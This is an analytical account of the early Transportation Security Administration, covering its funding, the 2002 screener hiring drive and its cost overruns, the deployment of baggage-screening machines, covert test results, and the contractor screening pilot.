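The Senate bill would have charged airlines $2.50 per boarding passenger, while the House bill would have charged passengers up to $2.50 per one-way trip. The final act charged passengers up to $2.50 each time they boarded a flight, with a limit of $5.00 per one-way trip. The TSA could impose the fee by publishing a notice, without asking for comments, and was supposed to begin collecting it within 60 days. Courts could not review the agency's calculation of its costs.

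If the passenger fee fell short, the TSA could also charge the airlines. It could collect no more in total than they had paid for screening in 2000, and until fiscal year 2005 it could charge each airline no more than that airline had paid that year. These limits protected a struggling industry from an open-ended bill. The individual limit also rewarded airlines that had spent little on screening in 2000 by keeping their charges low.

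The fees could not cover the whole program. At the pre-attack volume of about 2 million people a day, $2.50 per person would raise roughly $1.8 billion a year, and $5.00 per person would raise less than $3.7 billion. Air travel had also fallen sharply since the attacks. The Congressional Research Service reported estimates of up to $5 billion for all of the act's measures, and the TSA sought $6.8 billion for fiscal year 2002. Taxpayers had to cover the difference, which kept the agency dependent on Congress. The act also barred the TSA from collecting any fee unless an appropriations law had provided for spending the money.

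The act authorized $1.5 billion over two years to reimburse airports, parking lots and some airport vendors for the cost of meeting new security requirements, but Congress still had to appropriate the money.

### A mandate for all transport

ATSA made the head of the TSA "responsible for security in all modes of transportation," which covered railways, ports, highways, mass transit and pipelines as well as aviation. The agency had to assess threats to all of them and coordinate domestic transport in a national emergency. But its authority did not replace that of other agencies, so it would have to share much of this work with others, such as the Coast Guard.

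The act required no workforce to protect railways or pipelines and set no deadlines for them comparable to those for airports. The TSA could spend the new fees only on aviation security. Even within aviation, the act set no date for securing freight on all-cargo aircraft, which the TSA had to do only "as soon as practicable."

The TSA concentrated on meeting its aviation deadlines. By mid-July 2002 it had about 4,000 employees, including nearly 2,500 passenger screeners, but had not yet taken full responsibility for any mode of transport other than aviation. It was negotiating agreements with other agencies, using one with the Coast Guard as a model. In January 2003, GAO again found that the TSA had spent its first year mainly on its aviation deadlines.

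The deadlines were probably not the only reason the TSA concentrated on aviation. The hijackers had attacked through aviation, so any new agency would likely have started there. Other agencies were also doing some of the security work for other kinds of transport. The Federal Transit Administration, for example, was assessing the security of more than 30 transit systems. But although Congress had made the TSA responsible for security in all transport, it measured the agency's first year almost entirely by what happened at airports. Officials who took staff away from airports in 2002 risked missing two deadlines, and they had none to meet for railways.

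The TSA's broad mandate became more important later, in the railway case. CN argued that ATSA only set out the agency's own duties and gave it no power to regulate railways' computer systems. The court disagreed because the TSA was responsible for security in all modes of transport and could issue the regulations needed to carry out that responsibility.

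## Hiring the screeners and installing the baggage machines

In January 2002 the TSA had 13 permanent employees, and by the end of December it had about 60,000. ATSA required it to put federal screeners into 429 airports by 19 November and have machines ready to check every suitcase for explosives by 31 December. It met the first deadline, but at the second, machines were checking about nine bags in ten. Both efforts cost far more than officials had first estimated.

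### The first decisions

Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta, his deputy Michael Jackson and John Magaw, the first head of the TSA, decided at the outset to meet the deadlines whatever happened. Government Executive's *Security Sweep* describes staff working 16 hours a day, seven days a week. A former consultant to the agency recalled that nobody ever discussed failing. Mortimer Downey, deputy transportation secretary under President Clinton, was more critical. He said in Government Executive's *Standing Guard* that transportation officials had called the dates impossible while the bill was still in Congress, that Mineta "got slapped down for that," and that the TSA then refused to discuss whether the dates were realistic. By comparison, the British government gave itself eight years to improve airport security after the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland.

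The three men also promised "world-class" customer service, which ATSA did not require. No standards for it existed, so staff had to write them before hiring could start. This took part of the year and made the tests and training more complicated.

Mineta borrowed executives from business because the TSA lacked staff. Kip Hawley, from a transport logistics company, oversaw the design of the agency, and Cliff Hardt, a vice president at FedEx, helped build the workforce. Working groups called "Go-Teams" each handled particular requirements of the act and reported to the handful of permanent employees. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005), many of the borrowed executives had run large operations but knew little about federal purchasing. The TSA had no overall plan linking the Go-Teams' work and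 did not set up a central management team until June, when about six months remained.

The agency hired companies to do most of the work. NCS Pearson, which ran testing centers across the country, would recruit the screeners. Lockheed Martin would rebuild the checkpoints and train the passenger screeners, while Boeing would install the baggage machines and train their operators. Government Executive found it ironic that the TSA was using contractors to replace contractors. However, the new contractors were doing temporary jobs for the government. The old ones had done the permanent job of screening badly, for airlines that wanted it done cheaply.

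### An order that doubled

The TSA invited bids for the recruitment contract on 18 January 2002 without specifying how many screeners it needed. When companies asked, it told them to assume 28,000 to 50,000 or more. Pearson offered to hire 30,000 screeners in 32 weeks for $104 million. It planned to use its existing centers and expected to assess about 35,000 candidates to fill the jobs.

Because nobody could define the job, the TSA could not negotiate a fixed price. It signed a labor-hour contract, under which the government pays an agreed rate for each hour worked. This gives the company little reason to economize, so the government has to supervise it closely. The TSA had one contracting officer at the time, who was also responsible for several other large contracts.

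The figure of 30,000 came from the size of the old contract workforce, according to Government Executive's *Transportation Security Administration may need more than 70,000 employees* (2002). Those screeners had mainly checked passengers and their carry-on bags, but the new force also had to screen every checked bag. Magaw later said the agency had hoped to train the same people for both jobs, but the deadlines left no time. In April 2002 Kenneth Mead, the Department of Transportation's inspector general, warned Congress that the TSA might need more than 70,000 employees in all. During the year the TSA's staffing models produced estimates ranging from 60,000 to 90,000 screeners.

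By June the agency had roughly doubled its order to Pearson. It also wanted 2,400 managers and administrative staff, a reserve of approved candidates to replace people who left, and a call center with 2,200 workers instead of 25. Officials were still arguing over the mix of staff and machines at each airport, so Pearson did not receive a schedule of airports until 14 June. That left about 13 weeks for the main hiring drive. Under the original plan, Pearson would have found about 940 qualified people a week. It now had to find almost 10,000 a week, counting the reserve.

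### From applications to hires

Pearson held 89 job fairs in 56 cities and advertised online. The response was enormous, as the figures in Government Executive show.

| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1.7 million | |
| Qualified for assessment | 418,908 | 25% |
| Completed assessment | 328,051 | 78% |
| Passed | 129,120 | 39% |
| Accepted a job | 61,292 | 47% |

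Another 66,219 people who had passed went into the reserve, so the last step was not a test. The DHS Office of Inspector General counted only 56,267 screeners hired by the end of the year. The larger figure presumably includes some people who accepted a job but never started.

Pearson had expected about six in seven candidates to pass the assessment stage, but only two in five did. Candidates took computer tests of English and aptitude, recognized objects on X-ray images, and identified hidden objects by touch. They also lifted boxes weighing 10 to 40 pounds for up to an hour, gave fingerprints, took a drug test and sat for interviews. The National Skills Standards Board, a small body connected to the Labor Department, developed the job descriptions and tests in one month. An industrial psychologist who worked on the project said this would normally take six months in government.

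Only 15 percent of the old contract screeners met the TSA's standards, according to Gale Rossides, a senior TSA official who had come from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms. She took this as a sign that the new workforce was better, but only tests at the checkpoints could show whether the new screeners found more weapons.

### The summer of 2002

By 13 July, 2,475 of the 33,000 passenger screeners the TSA thought it needed had reported for training. The agency had about four months to hire the other 30,525, or more than 7,600 a month. Stefani (2002) gave this monthly rate to a House subcommittee on behalf of Mead's office in *Aviation Antiterrorism Measures Progress Report*. Another 4,000 people had accepted offers, and subtracting them lowers the rate to about 6,600 a month. The TSA also needed an estimated 21,600 baggage screeners by the end of December.

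Hiring was hardest in the biggest cities. The three main New York airports needed about 2,300 passenger screeners, but after three weeks only 368 people had accepted jobs. There, 61 percent of applicants who took the first computer test failed it, and the agency had come to expect a third of scheduled candidates not to show up. The citizenship rule also excluded many applicants. William Hall, the TSA's security director at Kennedy airport, suggested that the agency help them apply for citizenship. The TSA needed women to search female passengers, but women made up only 24 percent of those who had accepted jobs at specific airports. The agency lowered its target for women from half to a third.

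A senior TSA official blamed Pearson for advertising poorly and choosing out-of-the-way sites. James Loy, who replaced Magaw that month, defended the slow start. He said that if the agency had hired 10,000 screeners early, they would have sat around waiting for checkpoints and machines, and critics would have called that a waste of money.

Lockheed Martin had planned to train people at 35 permanent sites, but the TSA moved the classes to the airports. Lockheed eventually set up 3,300 classrooms at 653 sites. Pearson usually made job offers on a Friday, and Lockheed began training the following Tuesday. New passenger screeners had 44 hours in class and 65 on the job, slightly more than the law required. Chief Learning Officer's *Transportation Security Administration* (2003) breaks the classroom time down into 17 hours of lectures, 10 on a computer, 11 of practical work and 6 of exams.

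A mobile force that grew to about 3,000 screeners traveled from airport to airport, working at checkpoints and training the recruits. This system depended on every airport hiring on time. In late July, 650 of the mobile screeners had to stay at Kennedy until the airport could hire enough permanent staff. This delayed training at other airports.

The rush caused mistakes. For one class in New York, Pearson supplied a list of 127 students, but only 63 people came, and 21 of them were not on the list. Lockheed's contract did not require it to bring X-ray machines, so classes practiced at checkpoints that had closed for the night. About 2 percent of screeners received late or incorrect pay, partly because temporary workers had to retype attendance records into the payroll system.

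Hiring then sped up. In August and September the payroll office added about 30,000 new screeners to its rolls, including some for baggage. On 19 November federal screeners were working at all 429 airports except the pilot airports, which used contractors. The TSA by then had a full force of passenger screeners, up from less than a tenth of that number just over four months earlier.

### Why recruitment cost seven times the estimate

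Pearson's contract grew from $104 million to $741 million. *Security Sweep* puts the hiring itself at $600 million, or about $10,000 per person hired, and another $100 million went to personnel work afterwards. Dividing the final $741 million by the inspector general's lower count of hires gives about $13,000 per hire, compared with about $3,500 in the original bid.

Much of the increase came from the number of people assessed, which was more than nine times Pearson's forecast. The cost per person assessed fell from about $3,000 in the original bid to about $2,300. That drop makes the contract look better than it was, because Pearson should have been able to spread its fixed costs over many more people.

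The most disputed expense was the use of hotels. The TSA wanted candidates to complete their tests in a single day within two hours' drive of their local airport, as the FAA had arranged for air marshals. Within a month of signing the contract, the TSA told Pearson to open temporary assessment centers instead of using Pearson's own. Pearson set up about 150, mostly in hotels. Each needed rented space, guards, temporary staff and a secure computer network. Pearson billed $435 million for these sites, and individual centers cost between $204,000 and $30 million.

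TSA officials acknowledged doing no cost-benefit analysis before choosing temporary centers. The inspector general found no record in the files that they had checked whether Pearson's existing centers could do the job, but could not estimate how much using them would have saved. The Vindicator's *Contract to hire screeners adds $343 million, but why?* reported that the switch added hundreds of millions of dollars. DHS officials said they had made the decision with Pearson, mainly because its centers had drawn too few candidates for Baltimore-Washington International, the first airport to get federal screeners. But if the TSA decided within a month of the contract award in late February, it had seen little of the hiring at Baltimore, where federal screeners took over in May.

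The best-known site was a resort and spa in Telluride, Colorado, where Pearson hired 51 screeners for five small airports. The trip cost about $1.7 million, or roughly $33,000 per hire. The inspector general gives $39,727 per hire, which would fit about 43 hires. A travel firm had looked at 13 hotels in four cities, and most could not offer rooms for long enough or a fast enough data line. The resort met the TSA's criteria, but meeting them made hiring for small airports very expensive.

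The TSA also lost control of its spending. By April it knew the contract might cost as much as $542 million, but its managers told Pearson to keep working without additional funding and to do whatever it took to meet the deadline. The contracting officer did not formally approve the larger job until 6 September. At one point the TSA's accounts understated what it had committed to pay by as much as $303 million, which put the agency at risk of breaking the law against spending more than Congress has provided.

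The Pentagon's Defense Contract Audit Agency later examined Pearson's bills at the TSA's request. It found $298 million in expenses without adequate documentation and said it could not judge whether the total was reasonable. A letter to the chairman of the House Committee on Government Reform (2005), citing the Washington Post, put the challenged amount at $303 million. Without adequate records, nobody could establish how much of this spending, if any, was improper. In December 2004 the TSA settled for $741 million, $144 million less than Pearson had billed.

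The evidence of waste was stronger for parts of the contract. Mead told the Senate in *Aviation Security Costs, Transportation Security Administration* (2003) that one subcontractor had charged $18 million, of which $6 million to $9 million appeared wasteful or abusive. The Department of Justice's *Company to Pay $5.6 Million for Allegedly Overcharging U.S* (2008) announced that Pearson had settled allegations of billing the wrong rates for subcontractors' labor. The $5.6 million payment was less than 1 percent of the contract.

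"There was no blueprint for this," Pearson's president, Mac Curtis, said in Washington Technology's *TSA screener work hits $700M* (2003). Rossides also blamed the short schedule, which kept the company from waiting for cheaper hotel rates. The inspector general accepted part of this defense, since hiring twice as many people would have cost more under any plan. The deadline is a weaker excuse for the failure to compare hotels with Pearson's own centers, because the TSA made that choice about eight months before the screeners had to be in place.

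### A new head and a cap on staff

On 18 July 2002, Mineta chose Loy, a former head of the Coast Guard, to replace Magaw. The official reason was Magaw's health, as he had had heart surgery in April. Observers told Government Executive that he was forced out because he had fought with Congress and the aviation industry. Magaw had run the Secret Service, and airport managers complained that he treated the TSA as a police force. Kent George, who ran Pittsburgh's airport, said that at first the agency "did not care about customer service."

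Loy gave more weight to passenger convenience and relations with airports, which disappointed some of the security directors Magaw had recruited. Anthony Zotto, the former director at Reagan National Airport, had expected to command law enforcement there. He said he and his colleagues began calling themselves "federal screening directors." By September 2003, 12 security directors had left the agency, which had 158 such posts.

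Congress was also losing patience with the TSA's spending. The agency had used up its first appropriation within months and wanted another $4.4 billion. Congress granted $3.8 billion in a law that Bush signed on 2 August 2002, but the law capped the number of screeners at 45,000. Mead's office had estimated in June that the agency needed about 62,000.

The TSA hired more screeners than the cap allowed. In February 2003 Mead counted nearly 62,000, of whom 28,000 were temporary. The agency probably reconciled its hiring with the law by not counting the temporary screeners, which left only about 34,000 permanent ones.

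Government Executive's *Too Much* reported that the TSA cut its screeners from 55,600 to 49,600 in the summer of 2003, through departures and performance-based layoffs. Legislators had seen screeners with nothing to do during quiet periods, and critics joked that TSA stood for "Thousands Standing Around." But idle screeners did not prove that an airport had too many, since someone idle in mid-afternoon might be needed for the evening rush. Part-time shifts would have dealt with the problem more directly than cuts. By July 2002 the TSA had agreed to use part-time staff, but a year later it was still introducing them at some airports.

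At Boston's Logan airport, the number of screeners fell from more than 1,300 to about 915. In one room, three people watched six screens showing images of suspect bags, with about 42 seconds to decide on each. George Naccara, the security director, wanted two people per machine. Screeners had fewer colleagues to ask for a second opinion, so they sent more bags than necessary to be searched by hand. The extra searches took staff time and delayed loading, which offset some of the savings from the cuts.

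### A machine for every checked bag

The TSA planned to buy about 1,100 large scanners and 6,000 smaller trace detectors. The scanners, each about the size of a minivan, use medical CT technology to take images of a bag from many angles, and sound an alarm if its contents resemble explosives. To use a trace detector, a screener swabs the bag or something inside it, and the machine checks the swab for traces of explosives. If the screener swabs badly, the machine can miss a bomb. Trace detectors are also slow, checking about 36 bags an hour.

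In 1996 the FAA had set a goal of equipping every airport with baggage machines by 2014, and ATSA brought that date forward by 12 years, to 2002. Stefani estimated that the United States would need at least three times as many machines as all the world's airports had in mid-2002. On 9 July, American airports were using 215 scanners and 273 trace detectors to check baggage, and nearly 60 percent of these had been there before the attacks. Scanner deliveries sometimes ran late because machines failed factory tests, and the TSA could not order the rest of the machines it needed until Congress approved more money.

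The existing scanners could handle 125 bags an hour, and Stefani thought each should check at least 1,250 a day. In May, 77 percent of the machines with usage data were averaging 750 or fewer. Airlines had to scan only the bags of passengers a computer program had selected, and could match the other bags to passengers instead. Stefani urged the TSA to use the machines more, partly to learn how many it would need.

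Boeing began work in June 2002. It had to survey more than 400 airports, propose the equipment for each, alter the buildings, install and maintain the machines, and train the operators. The best place for a large scanner was usually within the conveyor system that carries bags from check-in to the aircraft. But rebuilding these systems would have taken too long and cost too much, so the TSA put most of the machines in airport lobbies and planned to move the scanners at the largest airports later.

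GAO reported that by the end of 2002 the machines were checking about 90 percent of bags. The TSA used dogs, hand searches and bag matching for the rest. In the Homeland Security Act, Congress extended the deadline by up to a year, to 31 December 2003, for airports that could not meet it.

Some airports missed the new date too. GAO surveyed TSA security directors about conditions in late February 2004 and found that machines were checking an average of 98 percent of bags at 263 airports, but only 88 percent at the 21 largest. Still, the TSA had put machines into more than 400 airports about ten years ahead of the FAA's old schedule. Boeing (2005) said that "no one thought" the original deadline was achievable.

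### The price of using the lobbies

Machines in lobbies needed many more staff than machines in conveyor systems, because lobby screeners had to carry each bag to the machine, lift it on and off, and return it to the airline. In January 2004 the TSA estimated that a lobby unit with one scanner and three trace detectors could check 376 bags an hour with 19 screeners, or about 20 bags per screener. A scanner in a conveyor system could check 425 bags an hour with the equivalent of 4.25 screeners, or 100 per screener. Mead had estimated a smaller difference, with lobby machines needing twice as many screeners.

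False alarms added to the work because screeners had to open any bag that set off the scanner and swab the suspect items. In May 2004, after trials at several airports, the TSA began letting screeners clear some bags by looking at the scanner's image instead. One official expected that, in conveyor systems, this would cut the number of bags needing a further search by 40 to 60 percent.

Lifting heavy bags also injured screeners, and security directors at 110 airports with trace detectors called this a significant concern. TSA officials also worried that the crowds waiting in line in public lobbies would become a target for attackers, as crowds had in 1985, when gunmen killed 13 people at Rome's main airport and three at Vienna's.

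Boeing's contract grew along with the work, and by September 2004 the TSA had committed $1.3 billion to it, including maintenance and training. Almost all of the $859 million for airport alterations and installation had gone to the temporary lobby arrangements. Airports objected when they learned that Boeing had received $500 million of the $738 million Congress had set aside for altering terminals. They had counted on that money for their own building costs. The TSA considered the spending proper, and Boeing's job did include altering terminals.

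The DHS inspector general found that the TSA had overpaid Boeing by at least $49 million, according to the Associated Press article *TSA Accused of Overpaying Boeing for Airport Security Contract*. He also found that the TSA had paid the company at least $44 million in performance bonuses without evaluating its work. According to GAO, the TSA later reviewed the contract and told Congress in March 2007 that it had paid no excessive fees. Because the agency was judging its own spending, its review does not fully resolve the inspector general's findings.

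Moving the machines into airports' conveyor systems was slow. TSA and airport industry officials put the nationwide cost at between $3 billion and more than $5 billion. Logan spent $146 million to build 38 scanners into its conveyors. By January 2005 the TSA had promised to help pay for conveyor systems at only nine airports through its main funding program. Its analysis of those nine found that the savings would repay its initial investment in a little over a year. This suggests that the December 2002 deadline led the government to spend heavily on an arrangement it would soon want to replace at large airports. Waiting for conveyor systems would have saved money but left more bags unchecked for several years.

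### Checking bags by risk

The security experts' plan to sort passengers by risk would have needed fewer machines. As GAO described it in July 2002, a computer program would divide passengers into possible threats, people about whom little was known, and people known to be low-risk. Screeners would physically search the possible threats and check their bags by every available method, including by hand. Supporters expected large savings, since GAO thought the staff operating the machines could cost more than $1.6 billion a year.

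The TSA objected that the faster equipment used for most bags might miss explosives, so a bomber whom the program had wrongly classed as low-risk would face only the weaker check. Fully checking every bag would not require predicting which passengers were dangerous. The objection is stronger the worse a program is at identifying attackers, and on 11 September the airlines' checks had failed to flag nine of the 19 hijackers.

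In practice, the TSA did not give every bag the same check. At more than 300 airports it relied mainly on trace detectors, which depended on careful swabbing, and at the largest airports it used bag matching and other substitutes for some bags. The experts' plan would at least have directed the most thorough searches at the passengers who seemed most dangerous. But nobody had tested it against the TSA's approach, so the claim that it would have been as safe for less money was unproven.

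The TSA still saw a use for sorting passengers by risk. By September 2003 it was developing a new program to check their names, birth dates, addresses and telephone numbers against security and commercial databases. Each passenger would receive a risk score, which would determine how closely that person was screened. Critics objected that the agency had not explained how it would calculate the scores or how a passenger could appeal.

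## Testing whether federal screening worked better

At the end of 2002 the TSA had very little evidence on whether its new screeners found more weapons than the old ones.

### What the TSA counted

Most of the TSA's early figures measured activity, such as the number of screeners in place and the share of bags that went through a machine. ATSA required annual performance plans and reports, but GAO told the Senate in November 2003 that these tracked the agency's progress toward its deadlines, not the effectiveness of what it had deployed. The TSA's management database recorded absenteeism and machine repair times, but nothing about how well passenger screeners detected weapons. Counts of confiscated items don't reliably measure detection either, because a rise in guns found may mean that screeners are searching better or that more passengers are carrying guns, and nobody knows how many guns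 get through.

Figures on the workforce are more informative, because auditors had blamed low pay, short training and turnover for the old system's misses.

| Measure | Contract screeners before the attacks | Federal screeners |
|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover | 126% at 19 large airports, 1998–99 | 14% on average nationwide, early 2004 |
| Starting pay | $6.00 an hour or less at many large airports, about $12,500 a year | About $23,600 a year in 2002 |
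| Required or planned initial training | 52 hours | 109 hours for passenger screeners |

The turnover figures exaggerate the change a little, because the older one covers only large airports. Security directors at eight of the largest airports told GAO in early 2004 that 15 to 36 percent of their screeners left each year. Even 36 percent was slightly below the lowest rate in GAO's earlier survey, 37 percent in Honolulu. A weak job market may have helped, but it seems unlikely to explain most of such a large fall.

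Staffing problems remained. Eleven of the 15 largest airports that GAO visited had fewer screeners than the TSA had authorized. From May 2003 to January 2004 the agency used overtime equal to the work of about 2,300 full-time screeners, and shortages kept some screeners from finishing their training. Still, the TSA had largely fixed the conditions that auditors had blamed for screeners' misses. If those conditions had caused most of the misses, detection should have improved sharply.

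### The first tests

In June 2002 undercover TSA agents tried to carry fake guns, dynamite and bombs past screeners at 32 large airports, and almost a quarter of the fake weapons got through. Few federal screeners had started work by then, so the tests mostly measured the old contract workforce under federal supervision. Repeating the tests a year later would have shown whether replacing that workforce helped, but no such comparison is public.

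By September 2003 the TSA's internal affairs office had run 733 covert tests of passenger screeners at 92 airports, or about eight per airport. GAO noted that only about 1 percent of the agency's nearly 50,000 screeners had been tested. Eight tests are too few to judge an airport. If its screeners missed two objects out of eight, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 65 percent. The TSA called the results a "snapshot" and did not treat them as a measure of performance. The office had run only 168 tests of checked-baggage screening and the computer program that selected passengers for extra checks.

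Threat image projection, the FAA's system for putting false pictures of weapons on X-ray screens, could have supplied far more data. Officials had switched it off right after the attacks because they feared delays and panic if screeners mistook a false image for a real bomb. The TSA began restoring it widely only in 2003, a delay that agency officials blamed on competing priorities and a lack of training and staff. The system tests only how well screeners read X-ray images, so it could not have replaced undercover tests of body searches, but it could have tracked each screener's performance over time.

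The TSA was also slow to start the annual proficiency reviews that ATSA required. It first deployed federal screeners in April 2002 and did not expect to finish the first round of reviews until March 2004. In the meantime, about 28,000 screeners passed tests of image recognition and procedures that the agency used to decide whom to keep when it cut staff. Those tests did not require screeners to search a person or a bag.

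### The inspector general's tests

The DHS inspector general's office ran its own undercover tests. Bumgardner (2019) described four rounds of them to a House committee in *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations*. The round reported in September 2014 covered checked baggage. The TSA had spent $540 million on baggage-screening equipment and $11 million on training since 2009, but the auditors found no improvement over that period. They also found that the agency could not independently determine whether its machines were working to the required detection standard.

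A year later the office reported on body scanners, which are meant to find metallic and nonmetallic objects under clothing. The results were classified, but in June 2015 ABC News reported that testers had got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. John Roth, then the inspector general, told Congress that his office had tested eight airports of different sizes, including some with contract screeners, with consistent results. The testers were auditors with no special training in evading security. According to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, Roth also said the results had not surprised the TSA, because its own tests had shown much the same.

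The next round of checkpoint tests, reported in September 2017, covered 20 airports. The inspector general again classified the results, but an ABC News source said screeners had failed about 80 percent of the time, according to International Airport Review. In a statement carried by Good Morning America, David Pekoske, then head of the TSA, promised better training, procedures and technology. The agency accepted all eight of the auditors' recommendations, but by June 2019 the auditors considered only one complete.

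In February 2019 the office reported on whether unauthorized people could get into restricted areas at nine airports, and again it found weaknesses. Bumgardner blamed the problems found across the four rounds on complacent staff, vague procedures and the limits of the equipment. Better pay and lower turnover would not by themselves have fixed the procedures or the equipment.

The TSA also had trouble acting on the results of its own tests. GAO reported in 2019 that TSA testers had referred nine security weaknesses to a new process for fixing them, and that by September 2018 the TSA had not formally resolved any through that process.

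### The shoe policy and the newest audit

On 8 July 2025 Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem let passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. The TSA had required passengers to take them off because Richard Reid had tried to detonate explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight to Miami in December 2001. *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, cites a Wall Street Journal report that undercover tests had shown some body scanners could not scan shoes. On 26 August Inspector General Joseph Cuffari sent Noem an urgent letter about a significant finding from those tests.

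According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, DHS then classified the key finding as Top Secret and limited access to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. Cuffari wrote that from 18 September his office could not discuss the substance of the audit with the agency that had to fix the problem. He issued the final report in November, with a formal response due within 90 days. Noem testified that DHS had carried out all the recommendations, but in March 2026 Cuffari wrote that he had received no evidence of this. Ha Nguyen McNeill, the TSA's acting head, had testified that she read the final report in November and agreed with it. Her account is consistent with the restrictions if they covered only the key finding, or if DHS had relaxed them for her.

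DHS and the TSA called the inspector general's warning misleading. They cited more than 1,000 undercover tests as evidence that the change had not made airports less safe, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. But the number of tests is another measure of activity, and it is evidence of safety only if we also know what share of the tests screeners failed and whether the testers hid anything in their shoes.

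The shoes-on policy was still in force in November 2026, when Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, told a House hearing that it had never put travelers at risk. Price (2026) reported in *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing 'very concerning'* that a congressman had called a classified briefing on the subject "very concerning." The newest public evidence therefore concerns one possible gap in screening and includes no overall detection rate.

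### Why the test figures do not form a trend

The publicly known miss rates were 13 percent in 1978, about 20 percent in 1987, almost 25 percent in 2002, 96 percent in 2015 and perhaps 80 percent in 2017. Screeners almost certainly did not get that much worse, because their training and equipment improved over the same period. The tests changed as well, from FAA agents hiding objects in carry-on bags in 1978 to auditors testing a machine that detects objects under clothing in 2015. A tester who has found one reliable hiding place can push the miss rate close to 100 percent at a checkpoint that catches most other weapons.

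The same problem makes it impossible to tell whether screeners improved between 2015 and 2017. Even with only 70 attempts, chance alone would not easily explain a fall in the failure rate from 96 to 80 percent, but easier tests could. The TSA classifies the details an outsider would need to check this. The public figures were also leaked, and people have more reason to leak bad results than ordinary ones.

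Some testing errors can make security look better than it is. In 2006, TSA officials warned airports about undercover tests of access to restricted areas and passed on a description of a tester, Defense Daily reported. The TSA also found deficiencies in its covert testing process in 2015, according to GAO. An agency's tests of itself deserve less trust than the inspector general's, though in 2015 both led to the same general conclusion.

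The tests do show that, more than a decade after Congress federalized screening, auditors without special skills could get banned items past federal screeners in most attempts with at least one method. That is poor performance even if the screeners they replaced would have done worse on the same test.

### What the absence of hijackings can show

Attacks on airliners are so rare that many years can pass without one even if screening is weak. Defenders of the TSA can point out that nobody has repeated the September 2001 attacks, but airline security officials reasoned in much the same way before those attacks.

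Other defenses also changed at about the same time as the workforce. Airlines strengthened and locked cockpit doors, so a hijacker with a short knife could no longer expect to reach the controls. Crews and passengers stopped assuming that hijackers wanted to bargain. The passengers on Flight 93 fought back on 11 September itself, and it was passengers and crew who overpowered Reid three months later. He had boarded in Paris, so his case is no test of American screeners, but it does show how a plot can get past a checkpoint and still fail. Bumgardner counted screening as part of a system of 20 layers of security. (Not all of the other layers were strong either; his office had called the air marshals' contribution "questionable.")

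Weak screening may still deter some plots. Suppose a plot needs five people to carry one weapon each, and screeners catch one weapon in five. If each person's chances are independent, the screeners will catch at least one of the five about two-thirds of the time. If they catch only one weapon in 25, they will stop fewer than a fifth of such plots. However, the chances are not independent if all five people hide their weapons the same way, and a lone bomber needs to get through only once. Screening probably works better against large, careless plots than against a single attacker who has studied the checkpoint.

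### The five-airport pilot

The pilot program for contractor screening, which Congress had added to ATSA as a concession, allowed a more direct comparison. The TSA chose one volunteer airport from each of its five size categories: San Francisco, Kansas City, Rochester in New York, Jackson Hole in Wyoming, and Tupelo in Mississippi.

In October 2003 the TSA hired the consulting firm BearingPoint to compare contract screeners at five airports with federal screeners elsewhere. In April 2004 BearingPoint reported no evidence that any of the five performed below the average for federally screened airports, and some evidence that Kansas City performed better. It estimated that the contractors cost the government about as much as federal screeners would have. Clark Kent Ervin, then the DHS inspector general, told Congress the same month that the two groups had performed about equally poorly.

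GAO had warned that the comparison would be difficult. The TSA controlled training, assessment, pay and equipment at all airports, so the companies mainly decided on recruiting, scheduling and supervision. The pilot was therefore a better test of who should employ screeners, the question Congress had fought over in 2001, than of what contractors could achieve with more freedom. A test of that question should hold pay and training constant. The pilot's results suggest that the employer made little difference.

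The evidence for even that conclusion is weak, because the pilot covered only five airports, all of which had volunteered. BearingPoint also had to rely on the covert tests and management database that GAO had found inadequate.

The contractors' best result came from San Francisco, but events there also gave reason to doubt their test scores. In 2007 USA Today reported leaked results of TSA tests with fake bombs and bomb parts. Federal screeners missed about 75 percent of them in Los Angeles and 60 percent at Chicago O'Hare, while San Francisco's contract screeners missed about 20 percent. With roughly 70 tests or more at each airport, chance cannot explain differences that large. But the inspector general had already found that from August 2003 to May 2004, TSA and contractor staff in San Francisco tracked undercover testers and warned screeners that they were coming. The tip-offs predate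 the leaked tests and do not prove that anyone cheated on them, but they overlapped with the period of BearingPoint's evaluation.

Later reviews did not establish whether federal screeners performed better than contract screeners. In 2012 GAO compared contract airports with national averages on several measures, including image tests and annual reviews. Contract screeners did slightly better on some and slightly worse on others, and GAO could not attribute the differences to who employed the screeners. Roth's 2015 tests were more demanding, and he reported no difference between airports.

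The cost comparison depended heavily on what the TSA counted. In 2008 it estimated that contract screening cost about 17 percent more than federal screening. GAO objected that the TSA had left out some costs of federal employees that other parts of the government paid, including certain retirement benefits, and had ignored the income tax that contractors paid. The TSA revised its method and in 2011 lowered its estimate of the difference to 3 percent. Another change in assumptions could reverse a difference that small, so cost gives no strong reason to prefer either system.

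### The contractor program since 2004

The pilot's successor, the Screening Partnership Program, let other airports apply for contract screeners from November 2004. Few did. The TSA selected and paid the contractor, set the screening procedures and required pay and benefits at least equal to those of federal screeners, so switching gave an airport limited control and little chance of savings. In January 2011, with 16 airports in the program, TSA head John Pistole said he would not expand it without a clear advantage to the government. Congress reversed the presumption in 2012 by telling the agency to approve applications unless they would harm security or cost-efficiency. Even so, only about 20 airports used private screeners in June 2026, as Chappell (2026) reported in *Why do some U.S. airports have private security, but others use TSA?*

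In 2026 the Trump administration tried to widen the program. Its budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposed requiring about 250 small airports to use contractors, according to Representative Lou Correa (2026), a California Democrat. In May the administration launched Gold+, a voluntary plan under which companies would also handle specialized technology and more of the security operation.

The administration's most practical argument came from that spring's lapse in DHS funding. Screeners went unpaid for more than 40 days, and over 450 had quit by late March. On 27 March President Trump ordered the government to redirect other funds to pay them. At a hearing in April, McNeill suggested that private screening could prevent such disruption, TripInfo reported. A contractor can keep paying its staff during a lapse if the government has already funded the contract or the company can cover the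 wages itself. But the money still comes from Congress, which could also prevent the disruption by guaranteeing federal screeners' pay during lapses.

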